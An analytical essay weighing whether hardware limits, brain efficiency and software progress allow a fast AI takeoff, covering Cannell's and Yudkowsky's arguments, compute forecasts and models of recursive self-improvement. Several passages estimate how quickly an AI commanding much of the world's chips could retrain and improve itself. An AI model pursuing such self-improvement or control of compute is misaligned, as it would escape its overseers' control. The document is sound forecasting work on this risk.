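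Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, adopts the estimate that present technology could become two orders of magnitude more efficient, and gives a figure of about six for machines that approach the Landauer limit. The larger figure assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits at the Landauer minimum, which allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule against roughly 10¹³ today. As with DaemonicSigil's multiplier, a machine could erase so few bits only if it undid nearly all of its intermediate steps. A conventional multiplier that loses 1 electronvolt on each of 500 to 3,000 bits would be 2.3 to 3.1 orders of magnitude more efficient than Forethought's figure for today. That is in line with Ho and colleagues, and it implies that a gain of six orders of magnitude would require partly reversible machines, which nobody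 yet knows how to build.

By Cannell's count, the brain does 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per joule. Ho and colleagues estimate that an ordinary chip could do at most about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per joule, which is 12 to 120 times as many. This counts against the premise that brains are as efficient as any conventional machine can be, but the estimate covers only the arithmetic circuits and the short wires around them, and leaves out the energy needed to move data to and from memory.

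Efficiency also limits how cheap computing can get, though prices are still well above that limit. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 sold for $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips became free to make, the price of computing would fall elevenfold, to the cost of the electricity.

### Chips that keep memory and arithmetic together

Fetching an 8-bit weight from a GPU's main memory uses about 270 times as much energy as multiplying by it, according to typical figures that Ho and colleagues collected.

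Some of this waste can be removed without any new kind of chip. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a finding from November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. So operations per second have become a poor guide to how much useful work chips do. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims that its Blackwell chips produce up to 50 times more output per megawatt than the previous generation, Hopper, when running a particular language model. This is the seller's best case and includes faster links and lower precision, but even a tenth of that gain would beat the trend in operations per joule, which at 40 percent a year gives a factor of two in two years.

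Cannell expects neuromorphic hardware to close the rest of the gap. These chips store and process information in the same place, as synapses do. He told Kokotajlo that Moore's law will end as a series of barriers, each of which fewer kinds of chip can pass. In his view, the first barrier has already stopped serial processors, the end of energy scaling will stop GPUs next, and only neuromorphic chips will improve much further before they too reach a limit. In *Brain Efficiency* he predicts that software and neuromorphic hardware together will cut the power needed for one brain-scale agent from about 1 kilowatt to 10 watts.

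The best-known neuromorphic chips communicate in spikes and do no work for a neuron while it is silent. Intel's Loihi 2 holds up to a million artificial neurons and 120 million synapses. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Hala Point, a machine with 1,152 of these chips that was installed at Sandia in 2024. It has at most about 1.4 × 10¹¹ synapses, less than a seven-hundredth as many as the brain.

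Results with language models are encouraging but small-scale. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites a system of several Loihi 2 chips that used up to ten times less energy than GPUs made for portable devices and ran up to four times faster. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes a model with 370 million weights, whose activity is so sparse that it needs on average only about a fifth of the multiplications. The predicted saving over a dense model on the same kind of chip is a factor of 5.4 for each token (a word or part of one) generated and 3.5 for reading the prompt. These figures are calculated from earlier measurements with 24 Loihi chips, and nobody has yet confirmed them on a running system.

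Spiking models don't save energy on hardware that doesn't suit them. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) compares a spiking language model of the same name with a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, of about the same size. On an ordinary GPU, the spiking model used roughly 2,850 millijoules per token, compared with 905 for GPT-2, because the spiking model ran four times slower. Power was read only once after each run, so the figures are rough, but it is clear enough that the spiking model used more energy.

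Another approach is to do the arithmetic in the memory. Wires carrying the inputs cross wires carrying the outputs, and a device at each crossing stores a weight as its electrical conductance. The current through each device is the input voltage times the conductance, and the currents add up along the output wire. The grid therefore multiplies a matrix by a vector without moving any weights.

On paper, such circuits already match the brain's energy efficiency. *A 33.6-136.2 TOPS/W Nonlinear Analog Computing-In-Memory Macro for Multi-bit LSTM Accelerator* (2025) reports 3.4 × 10¹³ to 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, in the same range as Cannell's figures for synapses. But those figures are for one block of circuitry, not a whole computer. Comparisons on whole tasks vary widely. *Memristive In‐Memory Object Detection with 128 Mb C‐Doped Ge2Sb2Te5 PCM Chip* claims 4,180 times the energy efficiency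 of GPUs at finding objects in images. A chip that learned to recognise handwritten digits used 35 times less energy than a digital accelerator, according to the review *Hafnium-Based Ferroelectric Post-Moore Electronics*. IBM's NorthPole, a digital chip that places memory beside its processors, is up to five times as efficient as an H100 at recognising images.

*2D Memory Transistors for Neuromorphic Computing* gives some reasons for the spread. The analogue grid needs converters at its edges to turn digital numbers into voltages and to turn currents back into numbers, and these converters use a lot of energy. Many tasks also leave part of the grid idle, and researchers tend to report their most favourable test. The factor of five comes from a comparison with a modern data-centre GPU and is probably a better guide than the factor of 4,180 to what a finished product would gain.

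Size is a further obstacle. The flash-memory design in *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) stores 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, 10¹⁴ weights would cover 21 square metres of silicon, or about 26,000 chips as large as an H100. Engineers can increase the density by adding layers, but they are still far from fitting that many weights into one litre, the volume of the brain.

The right target may not be 10 watts. *More than MACs* (2025) objects to the usual comparison of a 20-watt brain with a GPU that draws hundreds of watts, because it ignores how much each produces. Cannell estimates that a person takes in language at about five words a second, which is 4 joules a word for a 20-watt brain. GPT-2 used less than 1 joule a token in the test above. This comparison proves nothing about the brain either, because GPT-2 is far less able than a person.

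None of these chips is close to running a mind, so if AGI comes soon it will run on something like GPUs, as Cannell also thinks. The hundredfold improvement from 1 kilowatt to 10 watts would then come after AGI. By his own numbers, AI can match the brain's ability without using up most of the room for hardware improvement. He told Kokotajlo that for the price of a GPU machine running 1,000 copies of one mind at human speed, a neuromorphic machine might run 1,000 different minds, with 1,000 copies of each, at 100 times human speed. A civilisation that got such machines a few years after its first AGI would be going through a considerable takeoff. Cannell mentions in the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that analogue minds may be harder to copy than digital ones, which might be a drawback for the AI.

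### Short timelines and biological anchors

Cannell uses the brain's efficiency to predict both when AGI will arrive and how fast AI will progress afterwards. He told Kokotajlo that it is an argument for short timelines. If a 10-watt brain is near the limit for conventional computing, it can't be doing far more operations a second than a current GPU, so nobody has to wait decades for chips that match it. The inference is sound, but it removes only one possible reason for delay. The other is that someone has to know what to run on the chips.

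Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast from biology in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several biological quantities as anchors to estimate how much computation training it might take. The lowest was the computation a brain does while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the highest was all the computation nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave the childhood anchor only 5 percent of the weight. She then projected better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets to estimate when somebody could afford each amount. Her median year was about 2050.

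Yudkowsky answered in December 2021, in the same essay in which he called the brain half a million times less efficient than it might be. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation in such different ways that the amount one needs reveals almost nothing about the other. How much an AI needs also depends on how well its builders understand the problem, so there is no fixed quantity to look up in biology. He pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who reasoned in 1988 from the computing power of the brain to human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky declined to name a year himself, but conceded that he behaved like someone whose median was well before 2050. (Cannell cites Moravec too, as a man who foresaw that computing power would bring smooth progress towards brain-like AGI.)

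Cotra's method has held up better than her median date, which she revised in 2022 to about 2040. Her basic assumption, that ability rises with computation, has fit the evidence well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the best score on Epoch's index of abilities has risen steadily as compute has grown.

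Yudkowsky was right that reaching a compute estimate based on biology would not deliver the corresponding ability, but he overstated the case in calling such estimates useless. Someone who took the childhood anchor seriously in 2020 would have expected something remarkable from models trained on 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-4 was remarkable. Neither forecaster's date has come yet, though progress since 2021 favours the earlier of the two.

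### Testing Cannell's training estimate

Cannell bets on the anchor that Cotra discounted. In *Contra Yudkowsky* he estimates that training a human-level AI takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The brain does perhaps 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second. Most connections in it are silent at any moment, so he counts this as up to 10¹⁶ operations on a GPU, which multiplies by every weight whether or not it matters. Thirty-two years is 10⁹ seconds, so

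10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP

He adds a factor of ten because GPUs are slow at reading memory. Forethought also uses the lower figure, 10²⁴ FLOP, for a human lifetime of learning.

In 2023 Cannell thought GPT-4 had used about 10²⁵ FLOP and called the model "proto-AGI". He wrote that AGI was close but would need "a bit more compute and/or efficiency".

The companies keep the training compute of their newest models secret, and there is no reliable public estimate for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so it has to be extrapolated from older models. At the fivefold annual growth in Epoch AI's trend, GPT-4's 10²⁵ FLOP would grow to about 3 × 10²⁷ in three and a half years. A second estimate starts from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, which trained on about 400 billion tokens. At the usual 6 FLOP per weight per token, its training took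 about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI says frontier training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which gives 4 × 10²⁷. If these extrapolations are even roughly right, developers have passed the top of Cannell's range by a factor of 30 or 40.

AI models have not reached AGI. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. One research group's tasks are a narrow sample, and the same models can do things that no employee could. But AGI, as most people use the term, would include the ability to do an analyst's job.

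The estimate was therefore too low as a forecast of what present methods need, probably by more than an order of magnitude. Cannell can answer that he always made it conditional on the algorithm, since 10²⁵ FLOP of the wrong calculation won't produce intelligence. But with that condition, the estimate means only that a good enough algorithm could succeed with that much compute, because the brain does, and no number of failed training runs can count against that claim.

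The miss helps his case against foom. He assumed that an AI improving itself must retrain at each step with ten times the computation, and that the whole world had about a million high-end GPUs, enough for 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a week. If human level took 10²⁶ FLOP, all those GPUs together could not quite complete the next step in a week. If it took 10²⁴, an AI might manage three steps. The chips running at the end of 2025 could do about 10²⁸ FLOP in a week at full speed, about 16 times what he allowed. But if human level takes more than 4 × 10²⁷, the next step takes more than 4 × 10²⁸, and an AI that controlled all those chips would need a month for it. Cannell lists signs that would make him take foom more seriously. The first is a training requirement at the low end of his range, which has not appeared. But his bound assumes that every step requires a full retraining, which an AI with better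 methods might avoid.

### When computing power piles up

This assumes that AGI arrives as soon as there is enough computing power. It could also arrive later, because nobody had the right idea. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg examined that case in their 2010 paper *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI runs on the most expensive machine in the world, and its owner can afford only one. If software is the bottleneck, chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful until somebody writes the program, and there is then enough hardware to run it in great numbers or at great speed from the first day. A longer wait makes the arrival more abrupt because more hardware is available by then.

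The surplus grows exponentially with the delay. The world's stock of AI computing has lately grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. At that rate, if an idea came three years after the hardware was ready, there would be 36 times as much computing as it required, and after five years there would be about 390 times as much. The end of chip improvement would make takeoff gentler in this case, because the surplus stops growing once chips stop getting better and budgets stop growing.

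In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that with the right algorithms, 1,000 GPUs could train a brain-sized model in a month or less, for about $1 million. The post predicts a slow takeoff because chips will have little room left to improve, but an AI that small could spread across existing chips and wouldn't need better ones for a long time.

Cannell replies that software lags hardware by only a short time, so no great surplus of computing power builds up. His example is video games, where each new generation of hardware opened up possibilities that programmers had not explored, and within a few years somebody like John Carmack, who wrote the game *Doom*, had pushed it close to its limit. This is plainly true of games. But if 1,000 GPUs were enough in 2022, software has now lagged for more than four years, while the stock of chips has multiplied many times over. It is hard to see how Cannell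 can be right about both the small hardware requirement and the short lag. If the hardware was not enough, the brain is a poor guide to what an AI needs.

### Slower, or only later

Better chips have contributed less than higher spending to the recent growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI, training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold. Better chips account for the remaining factor of 1.4. The table shows how long a tenfold increase in training compute would take if either spending growth or chip improvement stopped.

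| Spending | Chips | Growth a year | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as now | Improve as now | ×5 | 1.4 years |
| Grows as now | Stop improving | ×3.5 | 1.8 years |
| Level | Improve 49% a year per dollar | ×1.5 | 5.8 years |
| Level | Stop improving | ×1 | never |

The end of Moore's law would barely slow AI down while investors kept increasing their spending. It would matter a great deal once spending levelled off, because nothing else would then increase the available computing power. AI developers can't keep multiplying their budgets by 3.5 each year for much longer, so AGI in the late 2030s would face a much tighter limit on computing growth than AGI in 2028. The effect also depends on what counts as the end of Moore's law, which by some measures has already stalled, according to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*.

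Chip limits slow a takeoff if the first AGI already uses most of the computing power its owner can get, and if improving it requires more computing power and not just better software. The owner must then wait for the next tenfold increase like everybody else. There must also be no better kind of chip ready to manufacture. If a neuromorphic design with a hundredfold advantage were ready, takeoff would take as long as building the production lines, which is a few years at the present pace and perhaps less with AI doing the engineering.

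If chips stop improving before anyone has enough computing for AGI, the limits delay AGI but don't determine how fast it improves after it arrives. Suppose the best methods would need 10³¹ FLOP, and developers get stuck at 10²⁹. They might spend twenty years building more factories and power stations to reach 10³¹. The resulting AGI would use all the computing they had, and it would improve slowly. Or somebody might find an algorithm in the tenth year that needs only 10²⁶ FLOP. That AGI's owner would have a thousand times more computing than it needed, and could retrain it with ten times as much, and then ten times as much again, without buying more chips.

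## Whether better software could bring a fast takeoff anyway

An algorithm that does the same job with a thousandth of the operations helps an AI as much as a chip a thousand times better, and it runs on the chips the AI already has. Several of Cannell's critics raised this point with him, saying that Yudkowsky's fast takeoff would come from better algorithms, so the efficiency of the brain's hardware is hardly relevant.

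They have read Yudkowsky correctly. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, lists what a fast takeoff requires. The AI has to gain a lot by doing better computer science than its makers, using computing power it already has or can get quickly, without waiting for new factories. It then has to keep reinvesting those gains until it is far better than people at solving problems. He says he takes care not to rely on Moore's law for any of this.

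He prefers software because of compound interest. An investment that returns a hundredfold in a year sounds better than one that returns 0.1 percent in an hour. But a year has 8,760 hours, and an investor who can put each gain back in ends up with

1.001^8760 ≈ 6,300

times the original stake. Yudkowsky accepts that changes to an AI's code will hit a ceiling at some point, but he expects the AI to have climbed a long way by then.

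He borrows his vocabulary from the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons, which split more atoms. If each neutron leads on average to k new ones, the reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. The growth was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fragments of the split atoms. The "prompt" neutrons, which were released immediately, had a k of 0.9946 and couldn't have kept the reaction going alone. With a prompt k of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

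Better software can speed up AI progress sooner than new chips can. The physical limits Cannell describes, and the years it takes to build factories, hold back only the gains from new chips.

Nobody can calculate k for an AI. Yudkowsky thinks the evidence points against a value below 1. It would be below 1 if results grew only with the logarithm of the effort, as they do on many problems, and an AI working on itself would then soon gain almost nothing. But the evolution of human intelligence doesn't seem to have needed ever more time for each improvement, and psychologists have found many ways in which people reason badly. Yudkowsky sees no sign that the brain's algorithms are closer to the best possible than its neurons are to the limits of physics. These are reasons to expect some room for improvement, but we can't tell from them how much there is, or how long an AI would take to use it.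 Yudkowsky writes that the stretch before superintelligence might last months or years, or days or seconds.

Cannell answers that hardware still matters, because the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario eventually builds molecular factories to get more of it. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he calls such nanotechnology mostly a pipe dream, since living cells are already about as good as tiny factories can be. Even if he is right, his objection removes only the last stage of the scenario. An AI that went from human level to a thousand times better on existing chips would be dangerous enough without molecular factories. So he needs to show that the brain's software, as well as its hardware, is close to the best possible, and he has conceded that this part of his case is softer and less quantitative.

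### What fast vision shows

Cannell's best example is sight. According to *Brain Efficiency*, people recognise complicated scenes in between 100 milliseconds and a second. Each stage of processing in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds, because neurons have to collect a few spikes and pass the result on. Recognition therefore takes between ten and a hundred successive steps, and it is hard to see how anything could do it in many fewer. Cannell also points out that artificial networks trained on natural images learn much the same features in their first layers as the first visual area of the cortex. He regards the cortex as a general learning system that learns vision when it receives signals from the eyes, so he takes its efficiency at vision as evidence that it is efficient at everything.

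A task that takes few sequential steps can still require a lot of work, since each step can involve billions of neurons. Cannell acknowledges that the picture is more complicated for the size of the brain's circuits than for their depth. Recognising a face is also a very short task. A mathematician who spends 40 hours on a proof goes through about 14 million steps of 10 milliseconds, and we can't learn whether they were all necessary by looking at the hundred it takes to see the blackboard.

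Critics also pointed out that evolution has been improving sight for hundreds of millions of years and language for a tiny fraction of that. Old abilities should be closer to optimal than new ones.

Cannell partly agrees. In two footnotes to *Brain Efficiency*, he says that there is quite a strong case that the brain is inefficient at tasks such as multiplying large numbers, and that he isn't considering the many-step methods people use to discover theories of physics or create new learning algorithms. But a self-improving AI has to create new learning algorithms, so he has set aside the ability that matters most to a software takeoff.

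His second line of evidence is that evolution repeatedly arrived at similar designs. Primates, whales and elephants all evolved large brains along with long lives. By his count, people have about 20 billion neurons in the neocortex (the outer part of the brain, which does most of the learning), elephants have 6 billion and long-finned pilot whales have 37 billion. But all three are mammals and inherited the neocortex from a common ancestor, so this is weaker evidence than three independent inventions would be. It also fits poorly with his conclusion, because if the pilot whale has nearly twice as many of these neurons as a person, in much the same arrangement, then equally efficient brains can differ enormously in what they can do.

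One commenter under *Contra Yudkowsky* objected that the argument would also have ruled out the human leap over other animals. Cannell responds with his theory that language and culture caused that leap, and that it can't happen twice. But that theory is about how minds accumulate knowledge, so it could be false even if every circuit in the brain were perfectly efficient.

Another commenter noted that Einstein did vastly more for science than an average person on the same 10 or 20 watts, and asked why software couldn't take an AI further in the same direction. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates differences in ability, and that human ability levels off near the top. He sees no evidence that any of the roughly 100 billion people who have lived was ten times as able as John von Neumann. He also thought that harmful mutations keep most people below the brain's potential, but a different commenter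 objected that modern genetic studies don't support this as the main explanation. I find the levelling-off plausible for creatures that evolution built by small random changes, but it is poor evidence about what designers could achieve, since they can change anything they like. Cannell also accepts that some programmers are roughly ten times as productive as others, depending on the task. A company with an AI at the top of that range could make a large gain by copying it, without any new chips.

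### Learning from data

Cannell's third argument is that the brain needs few examples to learn. He compared people with AI systems on images, Go and language, using results from 2021.

He found that the best image networks roughly matched trained human experts when given about 100 labelled pictures in each category of a standard test. A person would need about 40 hours to look through that many pictures once, so neither networks nor people look wasteful in their use of data.

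He estimated that a professional Go player plays about 4,000 games a year for ten years, or 40,000 games, and that DeepMind's AlphaZero reached champion level after the same number. But he calculated AlphaZero's total from 100,000 training updates of 4,000 positions each, which is 400 million positions, not the 4 million he states. At his 100 positions a game, that is 4 million games, though the number of different games may be lower because the program can train on one position several times. In *Contra Yudkowsky* he says instead that AlphaZero trained on far more games than any human expert plays in a lifetime, which fits the corrected arithmetic.

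He also notes that if game-playing programs learned as much from each imagined move as people do, their higher speed should let them fit ten years of human practice into about five minutes. But EfficientZero, which learned Atari games, took about two hours, and AlphaZero took about 30 hours.

The gap is widest in language. Cannell estimates that a person takes in 10 billion words by age 64, while GPT-3 trained on 400 billion tokens. He converts these to 100 billion words, though the usual rule of three quarters of a word per token gives 300 billion. Training sets have since grown. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or 11 trillion words, and its 2025 Llama 4 models on more than 30 trillion tokens, though these included images and video. Most companies no longer publish the size of their training sets.

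| Learner | Words | Multiple of a human lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Person aged 64 | 10 billion | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 100 to 300 billion | 10 to 30 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 11 trillion | 1,100 |

Cannell predicted that a model of this kind would need three to four orders of magnitude more text than a person to reach human level. Llama 3 was trained on three orders of magnitude more and did not reach that level, so the prediction looks good.

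This comparison isn't quite fair, because a language model stores far more facts than any person does, and because people also learn from their senses. A person takes in 10¹⁵ bits over a lifetime, while Llama 3's training text came to only about 10¹⁴ bits at Cannell's 10 bits a word. By that measure, the model learned from less data. But most of a person's 10¹⁵ bits come through the eyes, and people born blind learn to speak and reason perfectly well, so most of those bits can't be essential.

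If Cannell is right that the brain learns much more efficiently than present AI, then AI has a lot of room to improve. Cannell puts a human lifetime at 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations, so if 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP has not been enough for AGI, present methods are at least 400 times less efficient than the brain's, and perhaps 40,000 times. But comparing the brain with systems that learn less efficiently can't show that it is near the limit of how efficiently anything can learn.

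Cannell expects developers to use up that room for improvement before they reach AGI. He writes in a footnote that he has found potential for "perhaps a few OOM improvement here or there" (OOM means orders of magnitude), but that AI needs much of this to become powerful at all. If so, the first AGI will have little left to gain from copying the brain's methods. But if developers reach AGI by spending more on wasteful methods, which is roughly what they are trying to do, an improvement of two to four orders of magnitude will still be available to the AGI, with the human brain as a working example of the better method.

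### How long one round of self-improvement takes

A better learning algorithm has no effect until someone trains a model with it, so Cannell's bound on retraining also applies to a software takeoff. The bound assumes a million GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ FLOP a second (about 10²⁶ FLOP a day in total), and a tenfold increase in compute at each step.

The stock of AI chips is now far larger, with 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. If it grows by the recent factor of 3.3, it will reach about 53 million at the end of 2026, enough to do 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP a day at the same speed per chip. The estimate of the compute needed to reach human level has also risen, because 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP seems not to have been enough.

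| Training run for human level | Next run, ten times larger | A million GPUs (Cannell, 2023) | All AI chips, end of 2026 | A tenth of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 hours | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 12 days | 5 hours | 2 days |
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 15 months | 9 days | 3 months |

These times assume that every chip runs at full speed and that chips scattered around the world can work on one model as well as chips in one building. Cannell thinks that without much better methods for coordinating distant chips, the useful total would be 10 to 100 times smaller. The last column is more realistic, because no company has much more than a tenth of the world's chips. In the bottom row, an AI with that share would need three months for the first step and over two years for the second, which is a solid argument against a takeoff within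 days.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that each step needs ten times as much computing, which is true only if the improvement comes from more computing. In a software takeoff, it comes from better methods. If the AI finds a method that is ten times as efficient, it can use the same 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP again and get a result that would previously have taken ten times as much. Each such run takes about nine days on a tenth of the world's chips, so six runs, for a gain of six orders of magnitude, take less than two months. Retraining therefore sets a minimum of weeks for a gain this large, not counting the time the AI needs to find the six methods.

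Full retraining may not be necessary either. A commenter under *Contra Yudkowsky* described a company with artificial researchers as good as its human staff, and expected it to do large training runs rarely and get most of its improvements by fine-tuning and combining existing models. Cannell largely agreed with the start of this description but disagreed about the training runs. He said that language models learn lasting knowledge only in training, and that if they came to learn continuously, as brains do, they would still have to do the training, only in smaller pieces. The commenter answered, correctly, that fine-tuning produces lasting knowledge too. A developer can also fine-tune a model with a very small share of the computing used to train it. But fine-tuning can't give an old model a new architecture, so whether full retraining is necessary depends on whether the large improvements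 require new architectures.

A bound based on final training runs also leaves out most of the computing used to develop a model. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research computing for final runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that never reached a product. An AI improving its own design would presumably have to run experiments too.

### How fast software improves now

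Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing a developer needs each year to reach the same level of ability. Their estimates vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several. For pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and others, 2024) estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of about 3 a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that progress in pre-training depends on the size of the model, with a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. For the whole process, including the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason, Parker Whitfill and co-authors estimated 3.5 in 2025, and Ho estimated 10 in February 2026. Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate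 is about 6.

The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given ability with the least compute.

| Estimate | Factor a year | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, small models, pre-training | 1.5 | 5.7 years |
| Gundlach, largest models, pre-training | 2.5 | 2.5 years |
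| Ho and others (2024), pre-training | 3 | 2.1 years |
| Whitfill and co-authors, whole process | 3.5 | 1.8 years |
| Epoch AI (December 2025) | 6 | 15 months |
| Ho (2026), whole process | 10 | 1 year |
| MIRI, catching up | 16 to 60 | 7 to 10 months |

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. In a discussion of these results with Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, the participants agreed that a factor of 3 a year is too low for catching up because it covers only pre-training. One of them preferred a factor of 10 to 30 a year. Critics of the MIRI estimate gave reasons to think it is too high. Newer models are more likely to have been tuned to do well on tests and to have seen the test questions in training. They also do more of their computing while answering, which isn't included in a count of training computing.

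The lower figures are more relevant to a takeoff. A company that is catching up knows that the ability is achievable, and it can copy methods and train on the leader's output, whereas an AI that improves itself beyond everyone else has no one to copy. But the high figures are evidence against Cannell's picture of software that reaches its limit soon after each new generation of hardware. If developers can cut the cost of a given ability tenfold or more within a year of first reaching it, the first version was far from the limit.

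Most of this progress seems to consist of small steps. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements made the training 33 times faster, an average of 4.4 percent each. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each one-percent gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold speedup took about 5,600 hours, or less than three years for one full-time engineer. The estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that a tenfold improvement in software can take fairly little labour, at least on a small model where a test takes minutes.

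### When improvement feeds on itself

All of these rates describe progress made mainly by people. If AI did the research, better software would mean more or better researchers, who would improve the software further. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call the case where this loop makes progress speed up a "software intelligence explosion". They say that hardware limits would then be irrelevant to how quickly AI could become extremely powerful, and that their analysis doesn't depend on sudden jumps in ability. Cannell therefore has to exclude a takeoff that is fast even though it is continuous and stays within every limit on chips.

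Whether the loop speeds up depends on one number. Suppose the stock of chips is fixed, AI does all the research, and software that is twice as efficient allows twice as many AI researchers to run. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles once. Then

length of each doubling = length of the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling is shorter than the one before. Here is what follows if the first doubling takes eight months, about the present pace at a factor of 3 a year:

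| r | First five doublings of software efficiency, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 | about 21 years |
| 1 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 8, 5.7, 4, 2.8, 2 | 1.9 years |

With r at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in 27 months. That can't happen, so r must fall at some point as software nears its limits. Eth and Davidson's paper left open how far away those limits are, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden took this up later in 2025 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They guessed that a software intelligence explosion would probably (about 60 percent) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, with about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. These are judgements based on thin data, and both papers draw on the same earlier estimates of how research effort has turned into better software.

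Cunningham and eight other economists have made the most careful attempt to find out where the loop stands now. They don't assume that twice the efficiency means twice the research, and multiply three quantities instead:

strength of the loop = return to research × extra research per point of ability × points of ability per unit of efficiency

Progress speeds up by itself if the product is above 1. They take the return to research to be 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. The loop therefore sustains itself only if one extra point raises research effort by at least

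1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 15 percent

Nobody has measured the middle quantity properly. Cunningham and colleagues derive an upper estimate from a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff said AI made them about four times as productive. The newest Claude model in their comparison scores 16 points higher than the model from February 2025, when such tools gave little or no measurable benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so the strength of the loop is a little under 0.6. Staff would have had to become about ten times as productive for the loop to reach the threshold.

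I wouldn't put much weight on the gap between 9 and 15 percent. The threshold moves a lot with the estimate of algorithmic progress, which the table above shows to be anywhere from 2.5 to 10 a year for leading models:

| Software progress a year | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6 | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 7% |

At Ho's figure of 10, the loop would already be strong enough. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold lately, which lowers the return. The fourfold figure is also very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. METR surveyed technical workers in early 2026 and got answers of 1.4 to 2. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only 4 percent a point, below every threshold in the table. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the economists call the calibration very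 loose and a first draft, but they also say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What could stop the loop

An AI company has a fixed number of chips at any moment, and its researchers, human or artificial, need them for experiments. A million AI researchers will make fast progress if thinking can largely replace experiments, but they will mostly be waiting for chips if every idea needs a test on a large model. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to measure how far thinking can replace experiments, using how companies shifted their spending as prices changed, but the result was inconclusive. Much depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If researchers can test ideas on small models, more efficient methods will let them run more tests and ease the chip shortage, but this won't happen if they have to test at full size.

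Gundlach's finding bears on this as well. If the best new methods help large models much more than small ones, some past "software" progress was really a benefit of having more computing to use it on. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, where ability depends on

min(software efficiency, training computing) × training computing

Once software efficiency passes the amount of computing available, further discoveries add nothing until more chips arrive. This would support Cannell's argument, because software could then never run far ahead of hardware. But the same economists point out that researchers may have found methods for large models simply because they had large models, and that they would look for other methods if computing were fixed.

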